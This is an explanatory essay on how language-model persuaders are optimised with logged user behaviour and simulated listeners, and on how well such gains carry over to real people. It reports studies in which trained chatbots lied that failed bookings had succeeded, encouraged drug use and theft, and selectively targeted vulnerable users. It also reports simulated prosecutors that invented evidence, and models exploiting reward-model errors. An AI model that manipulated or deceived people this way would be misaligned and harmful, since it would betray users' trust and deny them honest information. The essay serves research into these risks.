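where M(n) is how far the highest of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves the version with perfect scores (ρ = 1) and shows that M(n) can never exceed √(2 ln n). *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) derives the effect of imperfect ones.

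| Drafts | M(n) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 only doubles the gain, for more than 80 times the writing.

The formula also gives a rough idea of why commercial models gained so little. If we treat a whole conversation as one choice, the open models' gain of 2.32 points with 12 drafts implies that ρ × s was about 1.4 points. The commercial models' gain of 0.80 points with 20 drafts in the last experiment implies about 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the drafts were too similar, since heavily trained models tend to give much the same reply every time. The predictions may also have been less accurate. *Test-Time Personalization* argues that scores are least reliable among the highest-scoring candidates, where there are few examples and the differences are subtle, and a strong persuader's drafts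 may all score highly.

A bigger archive would improve the predictions, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using an automated score as the ground truth. The best achievable gain rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase added slightly less than the one before.

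A developer can avoid being limited by the number of drafts by using the reward model to train the persuader with reinforcement learning. However, the persuader then starts to write text unlike any in the records, and the reward model's predictions are least reliable for such text.

### Why successful conversations make poor examples

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to imitate 9,270 conversations that had worked, and the gain in persuasion was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. To choose these conversations, they predicted each listener's final opinion from factors such as starting opinion, age and politics, then kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended up furthest above the prediction.

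Most of these conversations probably did well by luck. Individual results in this study have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Suppose that the standard deviation of real persuasiveness between conversations is 2 points (a guess). The top quarter would score on average 1.27 standard deviations, or about 18 points, above the prediction. But real differences would account for only 2²/14², or 2%, of the variance in results, so copying these conversations perfectly would gain about 2% of 18 points, or 0.36 points. A reward model makes better use of the same records because it also learns from the failures and averages out luck over the whole archive.

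Luck at least doesn't favour any particular method. Records of human persuasion have a worse problem, the same one that made discounts look harmful in the shop's records. Suppose a charity's fundraisers tell a moving story to most of the people who look friendly, and give figures to most of those who look sceptical:

| Approach | Friendly people who gave | Sceptical people who gave | Everyone, as recorded |
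|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 50% of 800 | 10% of 200 | 42% |
| Figures | 60% of 200 | 20% of 800 | 28% |

Figures work better than the story on both kinds of people, but the story looks better by 14 points in the totals, so a model trained on the totals would learn to tell stories. Statisticians call this confounding, and it happens here because whatever the fundraiser said to people who were easy to persuade looks like a good argument.

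Choosing the approach at random solves this problem. If the fundraisers had tossed a coin each time, 40% of people would have given after hearing the figures and 30% after the story, so the records would have correctly shown that the figures worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly assigned issues, models and instructions at random.

Language models also introduce some randomness by default, because they usually pick each word by a weighted lottery. A text-only model can respond only to its instructions and the conversation so far, whereas a human fundraiser might react to a frown and never record it. If a developer stores the instructions and the full transcript, differences between replies to the same transcript are due to the lottery. This makes AI conversations much better than records of human salesmanship for learning what changes people's minds. However, two people rarely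 produce the same transcript after the first few sentences, so the developer still has to generalise from similar ones.

Even with good records, a reward model can predict outcomes accurately but be no use for choosing replies. It may predict well by recognising agreeable listeners, which doesn't help it choose among 12 replies to the same person, because the listener is the same for all 12. An assessor should therefore test how well the model ranks replies to one person rather than how well it predicts outcomes overall.

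### Testing a new persuader on old conversations

A developer with a large archive might hope to go further and find out how persuasive a new model is without showing it to anyone. This is called off-policy evaluation, because the records come from a different policy to the one under test. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) describes the usual ingredients: the situation, what the system did, how probable that action was, and the result. The standard method then gives each record a weight,

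weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy,

and averages the weighted results. If the old fundraisers gave figures to a random fifth of people and the new policy is to give them to everyone, each of those records counts five times and the others count for nothing.

This works when there are only a few possible actions. But the probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so small differences multiply. If a new model is 2% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 300-word reply, the weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. If it is 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.002. The estimate is then determined by the few conversations with the largest weights.

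Engineers can stabilise extreme weights, but this doesn't solve the underlying problem. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five versions of a chat assistant on 4,961 questions from the public. Their stabilised weights passed the usual check, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The old model had rarely written the kind of answer that the new ones typically gave, and no weighting can recover reactions to answers that aren't in the records. They show that the records' coverage of the new models' typical answers shrinks exponentially as texts get longer.

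Another method did much better, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. Each version wrote new answers, a cheap automated judge scored them, and the scores were then corrected using a small sample of expensive verdicts. The study also recommends checking a few expensive verdicts for every new version, in case the correction no longer holds. One deliberately unhelpful version failed that check. The expensive verdicts came from GPT-5, not people, so the study supports the method but doesn't show that it would work for persuasion. If it does, a developer would still need some live feedback, mainly to check the predictions, but a small fraction of the usual amount might be enough.

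Developers can also make the weights manageable by considering fewer choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) considers only the tool and style a health coach used at each turn, and does not claim to measure long-term value without bias. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) pools evidence across similar sentences. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the probabilities with which the original system acted greatly affect later estimates when data are limited, so a company that plans to reuse its logs can improve those estimates a lot by varying its system's behaviour in advance.

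Records of conversations and behaviour help a developer choose among approaches that somebody has already tried. This limits what a developer can learn about manipulation, because an ordinary assistant's logs should contain few deliberate attempts to do things like frighten someone or turn them against their friends. A model could still learn such tactics from books. But to learn from records when the tactics work, a developer needs records of someone using them, and criminals probably have more of those than AI companies do.

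### Predicting reactions to an unfamiliar persuader

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well records of people's reactions to some persuaders predict their reactions to others. It used a phone game in which 245 people made 87,204 decisions. In each round, a bot acting as a travel agent saw seven scored reviews of a hotel and sent the player the text of one. The player then accepted or refused the hotel, and earned a point for accepting a good one or refusing a bad one. Each bot followed a simple rule. One always sent the most flattering review, while an honest one sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one.

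Prediction models trained on data from 210 people who had played against six of the bots were tested on 35 other people playing against six different bots. The best models predicted about 83% of these people's choices correctly. So patterns in how people react to some persuaders carry over to new ones, at least when the new ones choose from the same reviews by equally simple rules.

The models did much worse on hard cases, with an accuracy of 53.7%. Hard cases were those where 15 copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, disagreed with one another. Selecting cases this way was bound to lower accuracy. But a persuader has most to gain from people who could go either way, who are probably over-represented among the hard cases. Adding simulated players to the training data raised accuracy on these cases to 60.8%, while training on simulated players alone gave worse results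 overall than training on real people.

The simulated players helped only if they improved with experience, as the real players did. People learn to distrust a bot that praises every hotel. Records of people's reactions to a tactic may therefore go out of date as people get used to it, and a persuader that relies on old records would be slow to notice the change.

The game is closer to manipulation than most of the evidence on logged data, because sending the best review of a bad hotel misleads the player with a real customer's words. However, the players lost only points and found out after every round whether the hotel had been good, whereas victims of real manipulation often don't find out for months that they were misled.

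### Learning from likes and clicks

Social media offers far more records than any experiment. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 1.57 million pairs of company tweets. The tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days and had similar content, but one got more likes. Such pairs approximate an experiment because the sender and most of the audience stay the same while the wording or the picture changes.

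After training on these pairs, small models beat models 13 to 100 times their size, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the researchers' own tests of persuasive writing. The skill carried over to other material, such as websites and debates. Without such training, most models were barely more accurate than chance at predicting which of two tweets would do better, so the trained models seem to have learned something from the records that they had not learned from earlier training.

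It's less clear that the models learned persuasion. People press "like" on things they already agree with, and a company's followers mostly like the company already. The pairs weren't randomised, so one tweet may have done better because it went out on a better day. The researchers also dropped tweets with fewer than four likes, and those might have taught the models what to avoid.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has better data. Advertisers often run the same advertisement with several different texts. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in the text, with at least 2,000 views for each version. They fitted a reward model to the click rates and used it to train a small language model that suggests new wordings to advertisers. They then tested the language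 model on real customers.

Given two texts it had not seen before, the reward model picked the one with more clicks only 57% of the time. If scores and click rates are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Noise in the click rates explains part of this apparently poor performance. With 2,000 views and a 3% click rate, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which may be more than the difference between two decent texts.

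The training still raised the click rate. In a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 advertisers, those who had the trained model got a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose model had only learned to imitate well-written advertisements. This relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03) came from a single round of training on old records from texts that people had written. Jiang and colleagues think that repeated rounds, using reactions to the model's own texts, would improve the model further and might let it discover styles that no advertiser had tried.

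Some of the gain may have come from the number of advertisements rather than better wording. Advertisers with the trained model created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. This gave Facebook's system, which favours the versions that perform best, more to choose from.

The project also shows how training on records can go wrong. After a certain point, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. To avoid this, the researchers stopped training early, using another reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements to decide when.

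### What keeps people talking

Chai, a company whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early attempt to train on users' behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) collected 50 million partial conversations. They recorded whether users kept talking and whether they asked the chatbot to try again, rather than asking them for ratings. They trained a small reward model to predict these behaviours and used it to choose the best of four replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer.

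The language model is very old by current standards, but two of the findings still matter. One is that each tenfold increase in records, from 62,000 rows up to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off. A popular product can collect records on that scale, but doing so with a paid panel would be very hard.

The other finding is that what people do today may be a poor guide to what they do next month. Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on new users for 30 days and compared them with a chatbot that had none:

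| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who looked only at conversation length would have chosen the version that brought back the fewest users of the three. The company's own procedure had this weakness, because it usually judged a new version over 12 hours and ran the 30-day test only if that version beat the previous record for conversation length. It would probably have rejected the version that cut requests for another reply. Irvine and colleagues knew that the return rate mattered more, but found it slow and expensive to measure.

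*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions came back less often than average, and those who came back most had shorter sessions. Users were not assigned to long or short sessions, so this may only reflect differences between types of user. Chai's randomised comparison is stronger evidence against treating session length as a measure of lasting influence.

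Keeping a lonely person talking to a chatbot can exploit them, so these results may be closer to manipulation than the advertising results. But Chai measured only whether people stayed, and some stayed because the replies were more fun.

### A company with a billion users

A company with a billion weekly users is hardly limited by the number of people it can test on. Suppose it tests two versions of a chatbot on 10 million people, or 1% of its users, and half of its users normally come back the next day. By the usual formula, it needs about 3.9 million people per version to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in that rate. It could run the test in a day or two, and then run another.

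A company whose model talks with users can also learn from their replies, without waiting for them to click on anything. People object, ask again or explain what they meant, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) shows that training on such replies improves a model. The experiments used a fixed set of old conversations, but the paper proposes a loop in which a model learns continuously from its users. Slow feedback is not much of an obstacle for such a company when users' reactions appear within the conversation.

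Running overlapping tests does not make late reactions arrive sooner. The company can start a new 30-day test every morning so that results arrive every day, but each result is for a version that is a month old.

Having many users also doesn't reveal what they believe. A click shows that something caught a person's attention, and a long session may mean that the person was fascinated or that the chatbot kept misunderstanding. Neither shows which way the person's opinion moved. A company that wanted to move its users towards a particular opinion would have to measure their opinions, either by asking them or by having another model infer them from later conversations. About 70,000 answers, from fewer than one user in 10,000, would be enough to compare two versions at the sample sizes worked out earlier for effects that have mostly faded after some months. But people might notice the questions,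 and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Purchases are easier to track, because an advertising company can often follow someone from the advertisement to the shop. Even so, Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal about each text. A company can't see many of the outcomes that matter most in manipulation. If a chatbot gradually persuades someone to stop seeing their friends, the logs will show only that the user comes back every day and stays longer.

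## Training against simulated people

A company's logs rarely show what its users believe, but a developer can ask a simulated user for its opinion at any point in a conversation. The simulated user is a language model playing a role, such as a doctor who distrusts a new hospital procedure. The persuader, which is the model being trained, writes a message and the simulated user replies. The developer then scores the message by asking the simulated user for a rating or by estimating how far its belief has moved. Training adjusts the persuader towards messages that scored well, and the adjusted version starts the next conversation.

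Simulated people always react to the current version of the persuader, as people giving live feedback do, but no real person has to take part. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users as a way to overcome the bottleneck of collecting real human feedback.

### What a developer gains

Simulating listeners may save more time than money. The best persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* had about 3,840 practice conversations, in 60 rounds of 64. At $2.57 a conversation, real listeners would have cost only about $10,000, but even at one round a day, the 60 rounds would have taken two months. The simulated listener replies and has its belief measured in about two and a half seconds.

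Simulated users don't need to consent, and a researcher can frighten or deceive them thousands of times without upsetting a real person. This removes what is probably the main limit on academic research into manipulation. Simulation also helps people who could never afford a panel of listeners. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) used a single gaming graphics card to train a charity fundraising system, although it only learned which of 27 strategies to use and mostly reused sentences that people had written.

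A simulated user can also have the same conversation for the first time more than once. The developer can go back to any point, try several messages on the same listener and compare the results. Roughly,

result = listener's disposition + effect of the message + chance.

With real people, each message goes to a different listener, so differences in disposition make it harder to compare the messages' effects. A simulated listener can receive every message with the same disposition, which removes this source of variance. If disposition accounts for three quarters of the variance in results, the developer needs only a quarter as many conversations to detect the same difference between messages.

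Simulation also makes it easier to tell which message changed the listener's mind. In *Implicit Beliefs*, the researchers copy the conversation after every turn, ask the copy three yes-or-no questions (for example, whether the listener has become more open to the proposal) and then delete the copy. For each question,

belief = P(yes) − P(no),

where P is the probability that the listening model gives to each answer. Belief runs from −1 to 1, and the persuader earns credit for each turn according to how much it rises. In one test case, a lab manager had to persuade a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. A single message, which offered a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, earned 72% of the credit for the whole conversation. Real people would soon find it odd to answer three questions after every message, but the simulated listener carries on with no record of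 them.

### What the loop takes for granted

All of this helps only if simulated users react as people would. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing simulated users give in too easily when the other side refuses their terms. A persuader learns little if all its attempts succeed, because training has no failures to compare them with.

Zhang and colleagues built a more resistant simulator and tested it against tricks such as false urgency and appeals to money already spent. They also used it to train sales and hiring agents, which did better than agents trained against DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model. The advantage was largest with assertive customers on a tight budget and with cautious, demanding experts. The researchers describe these as types of real user, but it's unclear whether real users took part in the test.

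People also differ in how they weigh evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models tend to update their beliefs roughly as probability theory says they should, whereas people often don't. One of the formulas they use to describe human listeners is

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β,

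where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. An ideal reasoner has α = β = 1. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence of strength 4. An ideal reasoner moves to 50%. A juror who underweights new evidence (β = 0.5) moves only to 33%, and one who gives too little weight to the starting odds (α = 0.5) moves to 67%.

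A persuader that practises only on ideal reasoners gets no practice on the other two kinds of listener. Cheng and colleagues found that practising on a mixture of listeners increased average belief change by 2.5% to 12%, compared with practising on ideal reasoners alone. The gain is modest, and one of the listeners in the test was another language model, GPT-5-mini.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

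In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues first demonstrated how this kind of training can go wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In most of the experiments, the same model supplied the users' ratings. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to respond as it had in the best-rated conversations and less likely to respond as it had in the worst-rated ones.

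The training covered four settings. In conversations about personal problems, users rated the chatbot highly when it supported what they wanted to do, and it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When users asked it to book something, the booking system always failed, and they disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. When users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it gave advice that left out the risks. In political conversations, it strongly agreed with users however extreme their views were.

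The chatbot had behaved well before training, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though it could first arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues got similar results with other models, the largest of which was about three times the size of this one.

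The advice setting shows how a model can learn from approval ratings to steer people towards a particular action. Such ratings normally give it no incentive to do this. But in this setting, simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to make users much more likely to take it.

The chatbot could also learn whom to manipulate. In another version of the experiment on personal problems, only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to use what it knew about each user to encourage this group and give everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the statement that these users were gullible. Targeting susceptible people is closer to what a fraudster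 needs to do than anything ordinary approval ratings teach. It is also hard to detect, since these models looked no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective.

The researchers acknowledge that the settings were artificial. Real booking systems don't fail every time, and harmful choices don't reliably make users happier. They consider the simulated ratings plausible for some minorities of users, but not for users in general. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They didn't train on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

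The experiments are good evidence that a model will find a weakness in its listener during training if there is one, but much weaker evidence about human weaknesses, because the researchers wrote the listeners' weaknesses into the simulation. The conversations were also very short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten replies, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further, so they did not show that a model can learn to manipulate someone gradually.

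### Training a model to change minds

Those chatbots were trained to earn ratings, but other researchers have used simulated listeners to train models directly for persuasion. An early example is PersuGPT, from *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024). At each point in a conversation, PersuGPT wrote two replies and continued the conversation from each with a simulated user, and GPT-4 chose the better outcome. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You trained a very small model to argue about controversial topics. In January 2026, Zeng and colleagues added a running estimate of the listener's personality to their charity fundraising model. *Implicit Beliefs* (October 2026) introduced listeners with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a dislike of being pressured.

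| Study | Who played the listener | What counted as success | Before and after training | What real people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | A model trained on conversations written by GPT-4 | ChatGPT prefers the reply to one by GPT-4 | 47.8% → 60.4% of comparisons | Rated the replies |
| Cheng and You | Llama 3.1 8B | Movement on a seven-point opinion scale | 0.21 → 0.38 points | Judged whether the listener's reactions were plausible |
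| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Predicted agreement and donations, with few changes of mind | Higher predicted totals with personality estimates | Supplied the old conversations behind the predictions |
| *Implicit Beliefs* | Qwen3-14B | Listener accepts the request in full | 5.0% → 52.5% of cases | Nothing |

The last result is the most impressive because a small model succeeded about twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 25.8% with the same instructions but no such training. The best version trained without the belief questions reached 35.8%, so feedback on each turn seems to have helped a lot. Most of the gain came from listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided. Outright refusals rose from 4.2% to 9.2%.

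A persuader can also make a listener more receptive without getting a commitment. A version trained only to raise the listener's belief won full acceptance in 19.2% of cases. Another version, trained with more weight on belief relative to the final decision, left listeners just as receptive as the best persuader did but won full acceptance in 30.0% of cases. This second version had looked the best during training of those compared, so practice scores can mislead even when the practice partner and the test listener are the same model.

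About 80% of the time, the trained persuader opened with a question about the listener's concerns. This is an apparent improvement on MindGames, where models rarely asked what the listener wanted. However, every persuader's instructions already recommended asking before arguing, and the listener was told to hold out until its concerns were resolved. According to the study, success partly measures how well a model follows this advice. Training may have taught the model to apply a method it had been given rather than to work out for itself how to read people.

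Zeng and colleagues' result is much weaker. They fitted three small models to real charity conversations, to predict whether someone would agree to donate, how much they would give and whether they would change their mind. The predictions explained 1.5%, 15.5% and 6.3% of the variation, respectively, and the first figure could be due to chance. They then trained the persuader to maximise the predicted values and also used predicted values to evaluate it, so it could score better just by exploiting the models' mistakes. They acknowledge that such errors may have affected what the persuader learned. The simulated donor was also sometimes unconvincing. In their sample conversation, the fundraiser asks how much it would like to give, and it asks in reply whether $2 would feel comfortable for the fundraiser.

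### When only belief change counts

Rewarding a model only for changing beliefs may make it manipulative. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easy to identify. After each of three exchanges, a larger model playing the juror reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from raising that probability.

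With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 points to 86 for one prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for another, out of a possible 90. The prosecutors also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six, and they became much more likely to misrepresent the real evidence and to press the juror to change its belief. They also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues had them sell house viewings or give nutrition advice, which they had not practised.

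Not all the inventions were deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the prosecutors whether invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising them as inventions. So a persuader can become more misleading partly because it loses track of the evidence.

Logical argument was linked to larger changes in belief, but so were invention and misrepresentation, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. The prosecutors best balanced persuasiveness and honesty when they were given guidance on acceptable tactics and penalised for using others.

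A more resistant listener is therefore not always a better practice partner. The prosecutor invented claims in 73% of trials after training against a juror who started at 50%, and in almost all trials after training against the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror was apparently easy to fool despite being hard to persuade. Inventing claims would have failed against a juror who checked them against the evidence, so what a persuader learns probably depends on how the simulated listener resists as well as how much.

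### Circular tests

A persuader that learns only from a language model's reactions may be learning what moves language models. If another language model then measures the result, the test is circular and can't reveal the problem. The measured gain could have three parts:

gain in the test = what also moves people + what moves language models in general + what moves only the practice partner.

Testing the persuader on a different language model removes only the gains that come from exploiting its practice partner's quirks. When Cheng and You did this, training added 0.33 points with a Mistral model as the listener and about 0.07 with a Qwen model, compared with 0.17 with the practice partner. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs* won full acceptance in 75% of cases when GPT-5.6 Luna played the listener and in 45% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. So these persuaders had learned more than the quirks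 of one model. But language models learn from much the same text, and most get similar training to be helpful, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have. In *Implicit Beliefs*, the new listeners also followed the same written rules about when to accept.

Some results seem to tell us more about language models than about persuasion. Before any training, Cheng and You's persuader moved the Mistral listener by 1.34 points and the Llama listener by 0.21. Changing the listener made more than six times as much difference as training the persuader. In *Implicit Beliefs*, listeners who resisted because the request threatened their self-image were the most likely of the four types to accept when Qwen played them and the least likely when Claude did. If these simulations captured how such people behave, the choice of model shouldn't matter so much.

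The prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials learned phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which are better suited to a program that has to report a number than to a human juror.

Language models may also be biased judges. After Jin and colleagues trained PersuGPT further on real fundraising conversations, its wording became more like what people had written, but the share of comparisons it won with ChatGPT as the judge fell from 82% to 55%. PersuGPT may have become less persuasive, or ChatGPT may just prefer a different style. Jin and colleagues mention both explanations, and a test with a language model as the judge can't separate them. Cheng and You cite earlier work in which models' persuasiveness scores did not match human judgements well, but Jones and Bergen cite more favourable evidence.

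An assessor can recognise a circular test by checking whether the listeners in the final experiment were people or models. Practising on simulated listeners matters little if the persuader was then tested on real people. If the final listener was Qwen, Llama or GPT, the study measured how well one model persuades another.

The phrase "human evaluation" can hide the fact that the evaluators only read the conversations and weren't the people being persuaded. Jin and colleagues' annotators gave PersuGPT's replies an average of 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.22 before the simulated practice. They also agreed with GPT-4's choice of the better conversation in 85 of 100 cases. But when they called a reply highly persuasive, they were guessing how it would affect someone else. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 transcripts and judge the simulated listener's reactions. This is a useful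 check that the reactions weren't absurd, but the persuader never talked to these people.

An assessor should also check whether one model filled several roles, because any blind spot it has can then affect both the training and the check on it. In the Old Bailey study, the same model played the juror and counted the prosecutor's dishonest tactics. In *Implicit Beliefs*, a second copy of the listener graded the persuader's strategy during training. GPT-4 wrote the conversations from which Jin and colleagues' simulated user learned how to behave, and then judged which of PersuGPT's attempts had gone better.

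These gains can't establish how well simulated practice replaces live feedback, because that requires measuring effects on people. A suitable test would randomly assign people to talk with the version of the persuader from before or after training, and ask for their own opinions before and after the conversation. By the earlier estimates, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,540 conversations and cost roughly $4,000 in listeners' time. None of the four studies in the table included such a test.

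## Whether gains against simulated people carry over to real ones

Practice on simulated people can replace live feedback only if what a model learns also works on real people. In the cleanest test, which covered writing help rather than persuasion, researchers at Berkeley trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, then asked real people which copy they preferred.

### Changing only the simulator

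In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model and varied only the simulated user each copy practiced with. The same two language models scored all the copies' conversations during training, and the simulated users were all versions of a single model.

One of these simulated users was a role-player, a chat model instructed to act as a person with some goal. Most developers make simulated users this way because it needs no human data. Another was a fitted simulator, which the researchers made by training the model to write what real users had written in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

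Then 283 people each picked something to write, such as a blog post about taking up a language, and worked on it with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns. Language models gave the 0-to-100 scores in the table, while the last column comes from people.

| Practice partner | Score with that partner | Score with the fitted simulator | People preferring it to the untrained assistant |
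|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 → 82.5 | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants improved by 20 points or slightly more with the simulated partners they practised with, but real people noticed only one of the improvements. The 50.6% for the assistant that practised with the role-player has a confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%, which includes 50%, so people detected no benefit from that practice. The interval for the assistant that practised with the fitted simulator is 54.3% to 61.8%, a modest but real gain. In a direct comparison of the two, people preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator 57.3% of the time.

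The assistant trained with the role-player also scored 12 points higher with the fitted simulator, which it had not trained with, yet people saw no improvement. Some of what it learned may only have suited the language models that did the scoring. This weakens a common defence of simulated results, which is that the gains carry over to unfamiliar simulators. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also did well with two listeners it hadn't trained with, but an assistant can do that without improving with people. Tests on unfamiliar simulators seem more useful for comparing two trained models. The fitted simulator at least ranked the two assistants in the same order as people did.

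Better instructions made the role-player more useful for practice, but not as useful as the fitted simulator. Suh and colleagues tested assistants on 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations, with other language models as judges. An assistant that practiced with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Opening each practice conversation with a real user's first message raised this to 60%, and also giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, raised it to 61%. An assistant that practiced with the fitted simulator won 68% of the time.

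Replacing the best role-player's underlying model with newer and stronger ones didn't help much either, and the assistant's win rate stayed between 60% and 63%. By contrast, enlarging the fitted simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised the win rate from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without behaving any more like a user, whereas a larger model fitted to human messages imitates them more accurately. Making simulated practice realistic may therefore take human data as well as better general models.

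The choice of simulator also mattered more as conversations got longer. The fitted simulator's later messages were harder for assistants to handle, and scores fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player. The role-player's follow-up messages stayed easy. Winning someone's trust takes many turns, so this problem could be worse for manipulation than for writing a blog post.

Still, these tests measured helpfulness, where the user and the assistant both wanted a good piece of writing. A persuader often wants something that its listener doesn't. The fitted simulator helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, which depend heavily on responding to the user, and had no clear benefit in mathematics or programming. Persuasion that depends on reading the listener is probably more like the writing and role-play tasks. But a persuader that succeeds mainly by supplying many facts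 may gain little from either kind of partner.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people playing customers with simulated customers in conversations with an AI customer service agent. The 451 people and 31 simulators were given the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same agent. Each simulator received a score out of 100 for how closely it resembled people, based on measures of behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

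The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Simulated customers also gave more generous ratings. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

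A persuader trained on simulated listeners couldn't learn to draw out a reticent person if those listeners volunteered everything, and it would have little reason to avoid clumsy lies if they let mistakes pass. Even the human customers in this study were role-playing from written instructions. Someone whose own money is at stake may be even less patient.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the full range of real and simulated users, since a simulator can seem realistic in any one conversation and still leave out many kinds of people. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They then sorted the users' behaviour into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with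 zero meaning no difference. Two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The closest simulator on each task differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing, and the writing figure may understate the gap because that simulator had trained on overlapping data.

Some of the gap comes from human behaviour that simulators don't reproduce, which would leave a persuader unprepared for it. The rest comes from simulator behaviour that is rare in people, which could be worse for training because a persuader may learn to exploit a weakness that hardly anyone has.

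Size alone didn't close the gap here either, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters resembled real users more closely than one with 70 billion. In a preliminary test on writing, a small model also resembled real users more closely before it was trained as a chat assistant than after. Training a model to be patient and helpful may make it worse at imitating people, who are often impatient and unhelpful. Mehri and colleagues got closer to real users by combining simulators that behaved differently from one another.

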